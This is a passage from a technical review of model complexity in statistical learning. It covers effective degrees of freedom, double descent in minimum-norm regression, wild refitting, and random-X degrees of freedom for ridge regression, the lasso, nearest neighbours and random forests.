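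Hauenstein and colleagues recommend cross-validation repeated more than 100 times. Their strongest argument is that if estimating the penalty requires many refits anyway, an analyst who only wants to compare models can use those refits to estimate prediction error directly. This holds whichever method measures complexity better, but it does not help an analyst who wants the fixed-X error or the complexity itself.

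### Wild refitting

Wainwright (2025), in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*, uses a single refit to bound the error of a fitted predictor:

1. Calculate the residuals of the fitted predictor, or of another predictor chosen for this purpose.
2. Give each residual a random sign, multiply it by a noise scale ρ, and add it to the original fitted value.
3. Refit the procedure to these new responses.

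The analyst then multiplies each randomly signed residual by the resulting change in the fitted value and averages the products. This average, called the wild optimism, resembles the random-probe estimate but is used to derive an upper bound on the excess risk, which is the average squared distance between the predictor and the true function at the training inputs. With a suitable ρ, the bound holds with high probability for the predictor the analyst fitted, whereas the effective degrees of freedom describe an average over all the data sets that the noise could have produced.

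Wild refitting does not require equal noise variance, because each observation's own residual sets the size of its perturbation. But the suitable ρ depends on the unknown estimation error, so Wainwright also derives a way to bound that error by refitting. The main analysis covers penalised least squares and assumes that the fitted values never move farther than the responses do. Regression trees violate this assumption whenever a split changes, so the guarantee does not cover them.

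*Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends the approach to random inputs. Its method creates new responses from randomly signed residuals, then repeatedly draws two small subsets of the data and refits the model to each. This avoids retraining a large model on a full-sized data set, and it bounds the excess risk at new inputs as well as at the training inputs. The theory assumes that training finds the function with the smallest squared error in a class that contains the true function. A tree algorithm that chooses one split at a time may not find the best tree, so these bounds do not automatically apply to it either.

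## Least squares with more features than observations: complexity at training inputs and at new inputs

The effective degrees of freedom depend only on a model's predictions at its training inputs. Interpolators, models that reproduce every training response exactly, all make the same predictions there, so they have the same effective degrees of freedom even though some predict new data much better than others. To distinguish between them, a measure of complexity has to use predictions at new inputs. Linear regression with more features than observations is useful for studying this, because its predictions are still linear in the responses and the calculations can be exact.

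### Double descent and the minimum-norm solution

When the number of features p exceeds the number of observations n, infinitely many coefficient vectors usually fit the training responses exactly. The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The minimum-norm least squares solution is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty approaches zero. With fewer features than observations, the same limit is ordinary least squares, so one rule covers both cases.

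In the textbook picture, the error at new inputs falls as a model becomes more complex, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. The error of a minimum-norm regression often follows this U-shaped curve as the number of features p grows, up to a peak near p = n, where the model first interpolates. As p grows further, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal named this pattern double descent in 2019.

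*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak through earlier work on minimum-norm regression, including studies that varied the number of observations instead of the number of features. Near the peak, more data can make predictions worse. For example, with 100 independent standard normal features and noise of variance 1, noise adds about 1.0 to the error at new inputs when there are 50 observations and 10 when there are 90. The formula for these figures appears below.

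### Every interpolator has n degrees of freedom

An interpolator has n effective degrees of freedom, because each fitted value equals its response and so has a covariance of σ² with it. This holds for minimum-norm regression, however far the number of features exceeds n, and for single-nearest-neighbour regression.

All interpolators also have the same fixed-X error. An interpolator predicts yᵢ at xᵢ, so a fresh response there differs from the prediction by ε*ᵢ − εᵢ. The two noise terms are independent, so the expected squared difference is 2σ². Efron's identity gives the same result, since the training error is zero and the optimism is 2σ²n/n = 2σ².

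Curth and colleagues extend the argument to any measure of error. An interpolator predicts the training responses exactly, so its error at the training inputs depends only on how those responses differ from fresh ones, and is the same for every interpolator. Fixed-X error therefore cannot descend a second time once a model interpolates. They suggest this is one reason statisticians, who often studied fixed-X error, did not report double descent earlier.

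Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, illustrates the point with 100 observations, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a signal that depends on the first 50 features. Least squares on those 50 features has a fixed-X error of 0.375. Adding irrelevant features raises this error to 0.5 at p = 100, and adding more leaves it unchanged. Random-X error peaks near p = 100 and then falls.

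The classical number is correct for fixed-X error, and all interpolators are equally good by that measure. But Patil and colleagues point out that as n grows, the random-X error of some interpolators approaches σ², the lowest possible value, while their fixed-X error remains at 2σ².

### Measuring the weights at new inputs

The generalized measure of Curth and colleagues is n times the average of ‖s(x)‖² over any chosen set of inputs, where s(x) is the vector of weights on the training responses in the prediction at x. Averaging over the training inputs gives the train-time number, and averaging over new inputs gives the test-time number. Calculating the test-time number doesn't require responses at the new inputs.

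A linear interpolator must fit any set of training responses exactly, using weights that don't depend on the responses. At a training input, it must therefore give weight 1 to that input's own response and 0 to all others. Each weight vector then has length 1, so the train-time effective number of parameters is n. At a new input, the weights don't have to follow this pattern. They can be small and spread over many responses, or large and of opposite signs.

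Which of these happens in minimum-norm regression depends on how much the training inputs vary in each direction. Let v₁, v₂, … be the perpendicular directions in feature space along which the training inputs vary, and let d₁, d₂, … be the corresponding singular values of X. There are p such directions when p is below n, and n when p is above n. The weight vector at x has squared length

‖s(x)‖² = Σₖ (vₖ·x)²/dₖ²

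where vₖ·x is the component of x along direction k. Over the training inputs, the squares of these components add up to exactly dₖ². Each direction therefore adds 1 to the train-time number, for a total of p or n.

At new inputs, a direction's contribution to complexity is the average squared component of the new inputs along it, divided by that of the training inputs. If the training inputs' average is a tenth of the new inputs', the direction contributes 10. The model estimates a slope from a narrow range of inputs and applies it over a wider range, which magnifies the effect of noise in the slope.

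### An example with Gaussian features

If all features are independent standard normal variables, the average of ‖s(x)‖² over new inputs is the sum of 1/dₖ². With fewer features than observations, this sum is the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹.

The jth diagonal entry of this matrix is the reciprocal of a squared length, namely that of the part of feature j's column perpendicular to the other p − 1 columns. The column has n independent normal entries, and removing p − 1 directions leaves n − p + 1. The squared length therefore has a chi-squared distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up the p entries and multiplying by n gives

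test-time number = np/(n − p − 1), for p below n − 1

With more features than observations, the sum of 1/dₖ² is the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, and the same argument applies to the rows of X. Each row has p entries. Removing the directions of the other n − 1 rows leaves p − n + 1, so the mean reciprocal is 1/(p − n − 1). There are n rows, and multiplying their total by n gives

test-time number = n²/(p − n − 1), for p above n + 1

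The mean is infinite when p and n differ by at most one. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives an exact formula for the error from the same reciprocals.

With 100 observations and noise of variance 1, the results are:

| Features | Train-time number | Test-time number | Prediction variance at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 50 | 102 | 1.02 |
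| 90 | 90 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 0.11 |

The last column is the test-time number times σ²/n. At 90 features, it explains the random-X error of 11 in the earlier discussion of generalized cross-validation, of which 1 comes from the noise in the new response and 10 from the prediction.

The effective number of parameters at new inputs can be 1,000 with only 100 observations because these predictions are not averages of the training outcomes with nonnegative weights. For such averages, the number cannot exceed n, which is 100 here.

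Past the peak, the number falls because the training inputs become almost perpendicular to each other. With 1,000 features, each input's squared length is about 1,000, and so is every dₖ². A typical new input is also almost perpendicular to all the training inputs, so its prediction gives little weight to any response. In this example, the lower complexity comes from shrinking predictions towards zero, not from averaging more neighbours. With enough features, the number falls below 1, the value for predicting the mean response everywhere.

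### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues repeated one of the 2019 double descent experiments to find out what changes at p = n. They used 10,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. From the pixels they computed random Fourier features, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the pixels, so they could create as many features as they wanted. They fitted one regression for each digit to separate it from the other nine.

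To explain the resulting double descent, they proved that minimum-norm regression is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step constructs n new features from the original p, using the directions v₁ to vₙ and ignoring the responses. The second step fits ordinary least squares to those n features, so the responses determine only n coefficients, however large p becomes.

Principal component regression finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, called components, and applies least squares to a chosen number of them. If the features are centred, the whole procedure is the special case that keeps every component. This suggests two ways to increase the parameter count. An analyst can fit more components to the responses, or add excess features, which improve the components without adding fitted coefficients. In the usual double descent experiment, each added feature adds a component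 until p reaches n, and every feature after that is an excess feature.

Curth and colleagues then varied the number of components and the number of excess features separately. Adding components with the excess features fixed gave a U-shaped error curve, while adding excess features with the components fixed only lowered the error. They could move the peak by switching from adding components to adding excess features before p reached n, or remove it by switching early enough. Switching back and forth produced several peaks, including some beyond p = n. The error also fell a second time in models that never had enough components to interpolate.

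The generalized measure matched this account. Once p exceeded n, the effective number of parameters stayed at n for the training inputs but fell for new inputs. The number for new inputs rose with more components and fell with more excess features. One reason is that excess features made the smallest singular values much larger, especially when the model used many components, so fewer directions had a large 1/dₖ².

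For the regression that separates zeros from other digits, the double descent disappeared when test error was plotted against the effective number of parameters at the test inputs. The models with p > n then fell in the same range as the others, and the curves were U-shaped. The same pattern appeared on two other image collections and in the same paper's experiments with trees and boosting.

### An explanation or a new axis?

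Part of this result follows from the choice of axis. For a linear smoother, the expected error at new inputs is

σ² + average squared bias + σ² × (test-time number)/n

Near the peak, the last term dominates, so the error must rise with the test-time effective number of parameters, whatever caused the peak. On the other side of the U, the error rises as this number falls. That rise depends on the bias, so it is a finding about the data that the formula does not guarantee.

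The experiments that move the peak are stronger evidence, because they change how the features enter the model and the error responds as predicted. However, the 2019 tree and boosting experiments switched from enlarging one model to averaging several, whereas in regression a single fitting rule produces both descents. *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (Bach, 2023) proves that this happens even when the prediction problem stays fixed and only the number of random projections of the inputs grows. The "switch" at p = n therefore describes what the minimum-norm rule does, and the singular values explain why that rule first raises the error and then lowers it.

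The test-time number also leaves out bias, as Patil and colleagues point out. Belkin and colleagues' formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose the response depends linearly on a larger set of independent standard normal features, of which the model uses p. Let A be the sum of squared true coefficients for the features in the model, and B the sum for the omitted features. With q for the test-time number, the expected error at new inputs is

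(σ² + B)(1 + q/n), for p below n − 1

A(1 − n/p) + (σ² + B)(1 + q/n), for p above n + 1

Omitted features act as extra noise, so the test-time number multiplies their effect too. The new term, A(1 − n/p), arises because the training inputs span only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution loses the part of the signal that lies in the others. This loss increases with p, while q decreases.

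In one of their examples, there are 40 observations, 100 features in all and noise of variance 0.04, and the squared coefficients sum to 1. Belkin and colleagues compare two orders of adding features. One is random. The other, which they call prescient, starts with the largest coefficients, which an analyst would have to know in advance. In the prescient case the squared coefficients fall in proportion to 1/j². Their formula gives these errors:

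| Features used | Test-time number | Error, random order | Error, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 35 | 350 | 6.73 | 0.50 |
| 53 | 133 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The test-time number depends on the inputs and not on the coefficients, so it is the same for both orders. But with 14 features, the error is more than ten times as high in the random order as with the largest coefficients first. With the largest coefficients first, the models with 14 and 100 features have similar test-time numbers, but their errors are 0.12 and 0.67. Between 53 and 100 features, the error rises while the test-time number falls by four-fifths.

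Plotting error against the test-time number therefore does not generally put all models on a single U-shaped curve. Curth and colleagues' plots show a separate curve for each number of excess features. Adding excess features moves the curve left, towards lower complexity, but also down, so error can fall even at the same test-time number. The number accounts exactly for the contribution of noise when the smoother is linear, but it cannot account for how well the features suit the signal.

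*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (2025) proposes a different axis, replacing the parameter count with the size of the coefficient vector. In the Gaussian example, if the responses are pure noise, the expected sum of squared coefficients equals σ² times the test-time number divided by n. With a signal, the two can differ, because the coefficients also contain the part of the signal that the model has learned.

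*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses effective dimensionality, which it says rises until the model can fit the data perfectly and then falls as the signal spreads over more parameters. Curth and colleagues object that a related count, based on the curvature of the training loss, cannot explain double descent in linear regression. Without a penalty, this count stays at n once p exceeds n, as does the train-time effective number of parameters.

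### Why a small penalty removes the peak

A ridge penalty λ changes the contribution of direction k to ‖s(x)‖² from (vₖ·x)²/dₖ² to

(vₖ·x)² dₖ²/(dₖ² + λ)²

The new factor is at most 1/(4λ), however small the singular value is. The directions in which the training inputs barely vary caused the peak, and they now have almost no effect on the prediction.

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, observed this in a classification experiment with 512 training points, about a fifth of them mislabeled. Using minimum-norm regression on random features, he measured the excess error rate, which is the error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. It was 0.034 with 64 features, peaked at 0.33 with 528 and fell to 0.099 with 4,096, so the second descent did not bring it back down to its level at 64 features. A small ridge penalty removed the peak.

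Nikolaou also distinguishes training inputs from new ones, but in a different way. He proves that every interpolator stores the same amount of information about the noise in its training labels, so stored information, like the degrees of freedom, cannot be used to rank interpolators. He then measures expressed information, which is how unpredictable a model's predicted class is at a new input when the training sample changes. It was 0.26 bits with 64 features, 0.98 at the peak and 0.57 with 4,096, in the same order as the errors. In five of six comparisons of interpolating models with different numbers of features, the model with the lowest value was the best. Like the test-time number, expressed information can mislead when models differ in bias, since a rigid model that makes the same wrong prediction whatever the training sample has a value of zero.

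Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent has little direct relevance to practice, because regularization can remove the peak. They also note that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. In their view, explaining such a curve is worthwhile mainly if the explanation applies more widely. The difference between complexity at training inputs and at new inputs applies more widely than the account of the peak, because it matters for any interpolator, with or without a peak.

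### Bias at new inputs

Moving from fixed-X to random-X error changes the bias as well as the weights. Curth demonstrates this with k-nearest neighbours, whose effective number of parameters is n/k at both training and new inputs. A single neighbour gives no bias at a training input, but at a new input the nearest neighbour lies some distance away. Averaging several neighbours on different sides can then match the new input better than any one of them.

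In a simulation with 100 observations and five features, the bias at new inputs was lowest for an intermediate number of neighbours. Bias and variance both fell as the number of neighbours rose from one to ten, so there was no trade-off in that range. Even without noise, a single neighbour was not the best choice at new inputs, although it made no errors at the training inputs. The errors at training and new inputs differ here because of bias, while the effective number of parameters is the same.

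Curth concludes that interpolating noisy responses cannot be harmless for fixed-X error but can be for random-X error, if the model smooths more at new inputs than at training inputs. It therefore matters whether the training inputs will occur again. They can recur even outside designed experiments. For instance, if a data set records age only as "under 40" or "40 and over", people who differ in other ways can have identical inputs. Some methods for estimating causal effects also use a model's predictions at its own training points. Analysts often avoid this problem by fitting the model on one part of the data and predicting on another, and Curth advises them to keep doing so.

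## Ridge, nearest neighbours and forests on one scale: matching a model to a least-squares equivalent

The test-time number of parameters leaves out bias and applies only to predictors that are weighted sums of the training responses. The classical number of parameters is a model's fixed-X optimism converted into a number of least-squares features. A second approach instead converts the random-X optimism, which is the expected error at new inputs minus the expected training error. This gives a number for any predictor.

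### What new inputs add to the optimism

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, split the random-X optimism into three parts:

random-X optimism = fixed-X optimism + excess bias + excess variance

Here the fixed-X optimism is an average over both the random training inputs and the noise. The excess bias is the average squared bias at new inputs minus the average squared bias at the training inputs. The excess variance is the same difference for the variance of the predictions. The formula holds because each optimism is a prediction error minus the same training error, and both prediction errors are the sum of noise variance, squared bias and prediction variance.

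Bias cancels out of the fixed-X optimism. But if the bias is larger at new inputs than at the training inputs, the training error does not include the difference, so a penalty for random-X error has to include it.

Rosset and Tibshirani prove that neither excess can be negative for least squares. With a single feature and no intercept, the variance of the prediction at x is σ²x² divided by the sum of the squared training inputs. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so the variance at new inputs averages at least σ²/n, which is its average at the training inputs.

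The argument about bias compares the least-squares fit to the noiseless signal with the linear function that best approximates the signal over the whole population. The population function has the same average squared error at training inputs as at new ones. The least-squares fit is at least as close to the signal as this function at the training inputs, but no closer at new inputs.

For normally distributed features, the excess variance adds (p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the factor 2 in Mallows's penalty, whether or not the signal is linear. Rosset and Tibshirani checked this in simulations with 100 observations and 50 correlated features. The formula was very accurate for normal and uniform features, but the excess variance was considerably higher for heavy-tailed features. When the signal was nonlinear, the excess bias was larger than the bias at the training inputs.

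Ridge regression with a heavy penalty λ has negative excess variance, which can make its random-X error lower than its fixed-X error. When λ is very large, the weight of response j in the prediction at x is approximately xⱼ·x/λ. At a training input, one of these products is the input's own squared length, which is usually much larger than the others. With 100 observations and 10 independent standard normal features, the sum of the squared weights averages 1,110/λ² at a training input and 1,000/λ² at a new one.

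### Predictive degrees of freedom

Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, turned the same split into a complexity measure for linear smoothers. They left out the excess bias, because it depends on the unknown signal, and divided the rest by 2σ²/n, the fixed-X optimism that each least-squares feature adds. The result is

predictive degrees of freedom = tr(S) + ½(test-time number − train-time number)

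If the new inputs are random draws from the training inputs, the last two terms cancel and leave the classical number. For a linear interpolator, tr(S) and the train-time number both equal n, so the formula gives the average of n and the test-time number.

If a model interpolates along a line by copying the nearest response, each prediction's weight vector has length 1 and the model has n predictive degrees of freedom. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives weights z and 1 − z, whose squares add up to 2/3 on average. The test-time number is then 2n/3, and the predictive degrees of freedom are 0.83n. Luan and colleagues also tried splines of higher degree on 21 equally spaced points. The predictive degrees of freedom rose to 0.93n for cubic splines and 1.62n for splines of degree 11. Values above n require negative weights on some responses.

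For least squares, each additional feature raises the predictive degrees of freedom until p reaches n. Past that point, Luan and colleagues prove that the measure never rises for the minimum-norm solution if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With correlated features it can rise. They simulated this case with 10,000 random correlation matrices and 20 observations, adding features one at a time from 20 to 100, and the measure did not rise in 98 per cent of the steps.

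Luan and colleagues also redrew a double descent curve with this measure on the horizontal axis, using 20 observations and up to 100 features in order of importance. The models with fewer features than observations and those with more formed two separate but similar U-shaped curves over a comparable range. They recommend treating ordinary and minimum-norm least squares as two different procedures.

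### Matching the optimism of a regression

Patil and colleagues extend the idea to any predictor by comparing it with a reference model. The reference is least squares on d normally distributed features, with a signal that is linear in those features. Its expected training error is σ²(1 − d/n), and its expected error at new inputs is σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)). The random-X degrees of freedom of a model are the value of d at which the reference has the same optimism:

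d/n + d/(n − d − 1) = random-X optimism / σ²

Writing x for the right-hand side and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, whose solution between 0 and n − 1 is

d = ½[2n − 1 + nx − √((2n − 1 + nx)² − 4(n − 1)nx)]

The solution need not be a whole number. Unlike the classical number, it cannot exceed n − 1, because the optimism of the reference grows without limit as d approaches n − 1.

The assumption of normal features matters little in large samples, because the optimism of the reference has the same limit for a broad class of other feature distributions if d grows in proportion to n. The optimism also does not depend on how the features are correlated.

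The intrinsic version of the number uses pure noise in place of the responses, in both training and testing, so there is no signal for the model to miss. The emergent version uses the real responses, so its optimism includes any excess bias. For linear smoothers, the emergent optimism equals the intrinsic optimism plus the excess bias. The emergent number is therefore at least as large as the intrinsic one whenever the excess bias is not negative, as is the case for ridge regression, smoothing splines and minimum-norm least squares.

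When the optimism is small relative to σ², d is approximately nx/2, the measure that Luan and colleagues use. The two measures diverge when the optimism is large. Least squares on 90 normal features with 100 observations has 545 predictive degrees of freedom, but its intrinsic number is 90. The predictive measure assumes that every feature adds the same optimism, as in the fixed-X setting, while the matching equation accounts for each additional feature adding more optimism at new inputs than the one before.

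### Minimum-norm regression on the new scale

For an interpolator trained on noise, the training error is zero, so the optimism is the whole error at new inputs. Divided by σ², it equals 1 for the noise in the new response plus the test-time number divided by n. With 100 observations and 200 independent standard normal features, the test-time number is 101 and x is 2.01. Solving the quadratic gives 58 intrinsic degrees of freedom, compared with 100.5 predictive ones. The same calculation for other numbers of features gives:

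| Features | Predictive | Intrinsic | Emergent, signal variance 1 | Emergent, signal variance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 90 | 545.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 200 | 100.5 | 58.2 | 64.5 | 78.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 | 49.6 | 60.4 | 79.4 |
| 1,000 | 55.6 | 40.9 | 58.2 | 81.9 |

The noise variance is 1, and the last two columns assume that the signal is linear in the model's features. Under this assumption, least squares with fewer than 100 features is unbiased, and both random-X versions equal the number of features.

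Past 100 features, the intrinsic number falls, but the emergent number does not always fall. With a signal variance of 5, the emergent number rises from 78 to 82 as the number of features grows from 200 to 1,000, because the growing loss of signal outweighs the reduction in variance. Patil and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the intrinsic number falls as p increases past n. For the emergent number, they prove only that it reaches its maximum at p = n.

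The emergent number can exceed the number of features even in ordinary least squares. Suppose a regression uses 50 of the features that affect the response, and the omitted features are independent of those 50 and add 1 to the response's variance. The omitted signal acts as extra noise and doubles the optimism. The emergent number is then 69, while the classical and intrinsic numbers are still 50.

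### Why an interpolator cannot reach zero

As the number of features grows, the test-time number of the minimum-norm solution falls towards zero, so the predictive degrees of freedom approach n/2, or 50 in the example. The intrinsic number has a floor too. The optimism divided by σ² approaches 1, and for large n the matching equation becomes

d/n + d/(n − d) = 1

Its solution is d = 0.38n. With 100 observations, the exact equation gives d = 37.9. Least squares on 38 features has a training error of 0.62 and an error at new inputs of 1.62, a gap of 1.00. The interpolator has the same gap, with a training error of 0 and an error at new inputs of 1.

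One proof in the appendix to Patil and colleagues' paper gives the limit as zero, but their main formula leads to 0.38n.

The floor applies to every interpolator and to both versions of the number, because no predictor's error at new inputs can be below σ². Even an interpolator that predicts new data almost perfectly has at least 0.38n random-X degrees of freedom, while a rule that predicts zero everywhere has none. In the pure-noise example, the interpolator with a vast number of features makes nearly the same predictions at new inputs as this rule, yet it has 38 degrees of freedom. The difference comes entirely from the training inputs, where the interpolator reproduces the noise. Random-X degrees of freedom therefore measure the gap in error between training and new inputs, and only partly reflect how complex the predictions are at new inputs.

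Patil and colleagues interpret random-X degrees of freedom as mapping each model with more features than observations to an equivalent model with fewer features than observations. They fitted minimum-norm regressions with 1 to 300 features to 100 observations from a nonlinear signal. The regression with the lowest error at new inputs fitted the training observations exactly, yet had relatively low random-X degrees of freedom.

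### Estimating the number from data

Patil and colleagues give a recipe for estimating the emergent number:

1. Estimate the model's error at new inputs, for example by cross-validation.
2. Subtract the training error to get the random-X optimism.
3. Estimate the noise variance σ². If nothing better is available, use the estimated error of the best predictor found for the problem.
4. Divide the optimism by the noise variance and solve the matching equation for d.

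For the intrinsic number, the analyst first replaces the responses with independent normal noise of the estimated variance, then follows the same steps.

The third step is the weakest, because even the best predictor usually has an error above the noise variance, which makes the estimate of d too low. In the example with 200 features and no signal, using 1.25 for the noise variance instead of 1 would lower the emergent number from 58 to 52. The intrinsic number of a linear smoother avoids this problem, because its optimism is proportional to the variance of the noise that the analyst generates.

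For ridge regression, the lasso and other convex penalties, generalized cross-validation is a large-sample shortcut for the first step, using the classical number in place of tr(S). If the classical number is half of n, the training error is about a quarter of the error at new inputs, and optimism is the other three-quarters.

### Experiments with the lasso and a forest

Patil and colleagues compared the lasso's random-X degrees of freedom with its classical degrees of freedom, which is its average number of nonzero coefficients. They simulated data sets of 200 observations, with independent normal features and a signal as strong as the noise. They averaged each result over 500 data sets and measured the error for each data set on 1,000 new observations.

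In the first setting, 10 of 30 features affected the response. The intrinsic number matched the average number of nonzero coefficients for every penalty. The emergent number was much higher when the lasso kept few features, because the lasso was still missing real ones. Once the lasso kept somewhat more than 10 features, it soon included nearly all the real ones, and the emergent number then matched the number of nonzero coefficients. So in this easy problem, the classical count of nonzero coefficients was also a good guide to random-X optimism, although it is proved only for fixed-X error.

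In the second setting, 100 of 300 features affected the response, and the measures no longer agreed. When the lasso kept 100 features, only about half of them were real. The intrinsic number fell further below the number of nonzero coefficients as the lasso kept more features. The emergent number was above that count until the lasso kept about 100 features, and below it afterwards. The difference between the emergent and intrinsic numbers stayed fairly large throughout. Counting the selected features can understate or overstate the lasso's random-X complexity, depending on the penalty.

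The forest experiment used 2,000 observations and 50 correlated normal features, with a linear signal four times as strong as the noise. Patil and colleagues first enlarged a single regression tree until it interpolated, then fixed the maximum number of leaves and averaged more and more trees. The error at new inputs fell, rose as the single tree approached interpolation, and fell again as they added trees. The classical number rose until interpolation and then stayed constant. Both random-X numbers fell as they added trees, and the emergent number was consistently much larger than the intrinsic one. A forest approximates a linear signal with steps, so bias plausibly contributes a lot here.

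### Is the most accurate model the least complex?

Random-X degrees of freedom have the same unit for every method, so they allow direct comparison of ridge regression, k-nearest neighbours and random forests. Patil and colleagues compared the three methods this way on two kinds of simulated data, with 200 observations and 100 features.

On data from a linear model, which favours ridge regression, the best ridge fit had the lowest error at new inputs but was more complex than the best nearest-neighbour fit, with a much higher emergent number. On data designed to favour forests, the best forest had the lowest error and a much higher emergent number than either of the other two methods.

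The researchers then varied the sample size n from 100 to 1,000. On the linear data, ridge regression soon had both the lowest error and a lower ratio of emergent number to n than nearest neighbours. On the other data, the forest never had both. For the best nearest-neighbour fit, that ratio barely changed across sample sizes.

A model has a high emergent number when its training error is far below its error at new inputs. The winning models followed their training responses more closely than the nearest-neighbour fits did, and still predicted better. Choosing the model with the fewest degrees of freedom would therefore have given worse predictions, but these results do not mean that complexity is good for prediction.

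In another experiment, Patil and colleagues reused the linear data but shifted and rescaled the test inputs, creating a covariate shift, which is a change in the distribution of the inputs between training and testing. They calculated four versions of the effective number of parameters for each model, with and without a signal and with and without the shift. The signal's contribution, which reflects bias, is the average of the increases it causes with and without the shift. They calculated the shift's contribution in the same way. The two contributions and the intrinsic number add up to the total.

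Among the best fits of each method, nearest neighbours had the lowest intrinsic number. Ridge regression had the smallest contribution from bias, as expected with a linear signal. The forest had the smallest contribution from the shift. A single total would not show these differences. The experiment covers only one kind of shift on one simulated problem.

### The number comes after the test error

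An analyst can use the classical degrees of freedom to predict error, because they supply the penalty that corrects the training error. But to calculate emergent random-X degrees of freedom, as Patil and colleagues acknowledge, the analyst must first estimate the error at new inputs. An analyst who has that estimate can choose between models without converting it into degrees of freedom.

For interpolators, the emergent degrees of freedom contain no information beyond the test error. Interpolators have zero training error, so their optimism equals their error at new inputs, and the matching equation only changes its scale. Ranking them by emergent degrees of freedom therefore always gives the same order as ranking them by test error. A plot of one against the other rises by construction, so it cannot explain why some interpolators predict better than others.

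The intrinsic number is less circular, because it does not use the real responses. But it measures how a procedure behaves on pure noise, which can be misleading for methods that adapt to the data. In best subset selection, for instance, the search adds many effective parameters on pure noise but almost none when a few strong effects stand out.

Predictive degrees of freedom can still serve as a penalty, since they depend only on the smoother and the distribution of the inputs. Luan and colleagues added this penalty to the training error, along with an estimate of the excess bias computed from leave-one-out residuals. They set that estimate to zero when it was negative, which can happen near p = n.

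They tested the resulting criterion on cancer mortality in counties around the Great Lakes, choosing how many of 22 predictors to use. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, they compared the test error of the selected model with the lowest test error of any candidate:

| Criterion | 40 training counties | 150 training counties |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive degrees of freedom | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Mallows's Cp | 1.47 | 1.11 |
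| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian information criterion | 1.30 | 1.05 |

A value of 1 would mean that the criterion always found the best model. The predictive criterion had the clearest advantage in the smaller sample, where 22 predictors are more than half the number of observations and the difference between fixed-X and random-X error is large. But Luan and colleagues used another 598 counties to estimate the noise variance and the covariances of the predictors. Cross-validation requires neither estimate, and an analyst with only 40 counties would not have the extra data.

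## Random forests and boosted trees: why averaging can lower complexity

A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees. Each tree usually trains on a bootstrap sample, which is n observations drawn with replacement from the n training observations. At every split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the inputs. Bagging, an older method, also uses bootstrap samples but considers all inputs at every split. A forest of 500 trees grown on 1,000 observations can have more than 300,000 leaves, yet it usually predicts new data better than a single tree. The number of leaves is therefore a poor guide to a forest's complexity. The effective number of parameters is a better guide, but its covariance form and its weight-based form depend on different features of a forest.

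### The weights of trees and forests

A tree's prediction at x is the average response of the r training points in the same leaf as x, so each of those responses has weight 1/r and all others have weight 0. The squared length of this weight vector is r × 1/r² = 1/r. In a tree grown on a bootstrap sample, an observation drawn twice counts twice in the average.

The weight vector of a forest is the average of its trees' weight vectors. Suppose one tree puts x in a leaf with training points 1, 2 and 3, and another puts it in a leaf with points 3, 4 and 5:

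| | Weights on responses 1 to 5 | Squared length | Effective neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Second tree | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Average | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.22 | 4.5 |

The effective number of neighbours at x is 1 divided by the squared length of the weight vector at x. For a whole set of new inputs, it is n divided by the test-time number of parameters. If k equals this value, k-nearest neighbours has the same test-time number of parameters. The forest in the example averages five responses but has only 4.5 effective neighbours, because it gives one response twice the weight of each of the others.

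How much averaging helps depends on how much the leaves overlap. Suppose each tree's weight vector at x has squared length L, and the inner product of any two of them is cL. The squared length for a forest of B trees is then

L × [c + (1 − c)/B]

In the example, L and c are both 1/3, which gives 0.22 for two trees. If all trees are identical, c is 1 and averaging changes nothing. When trees are grown until each leaf holds one training point, L is 1 and c is the probability that two trees use the same point to predict at x. If c is 0.1, a very large forest has 10 effective neighbours at x, although each tree uses only one response.

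*Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) uses a two-point example to explain why such a forest smooths more at new inputs than at training inputs. Suppose two people in the training data differ in both age and income. A split on either variable separates them, so the algorithm chooses between the two splits at random. Either resulting tree reproduces both training responses. But for a new person with the age of one and the income of the other, the two trees predict different responses, and the forest averages them.

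### Fewer candidate inputs at each split

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, measured how the random choice of inputs affects the covariance-based degrees of freedom. They simulated data from three linear models and one nonlinear model, and grew forests that considered 10, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the inputs at each split. They estimated each covariance sum from 500 simulated data sets. For every maximum number of leaves, the degrees of freedom fell as the share of inputs considered fell. Bagging, which considers every input, always had more degrees of freedom than the usual forest, which considers a third.

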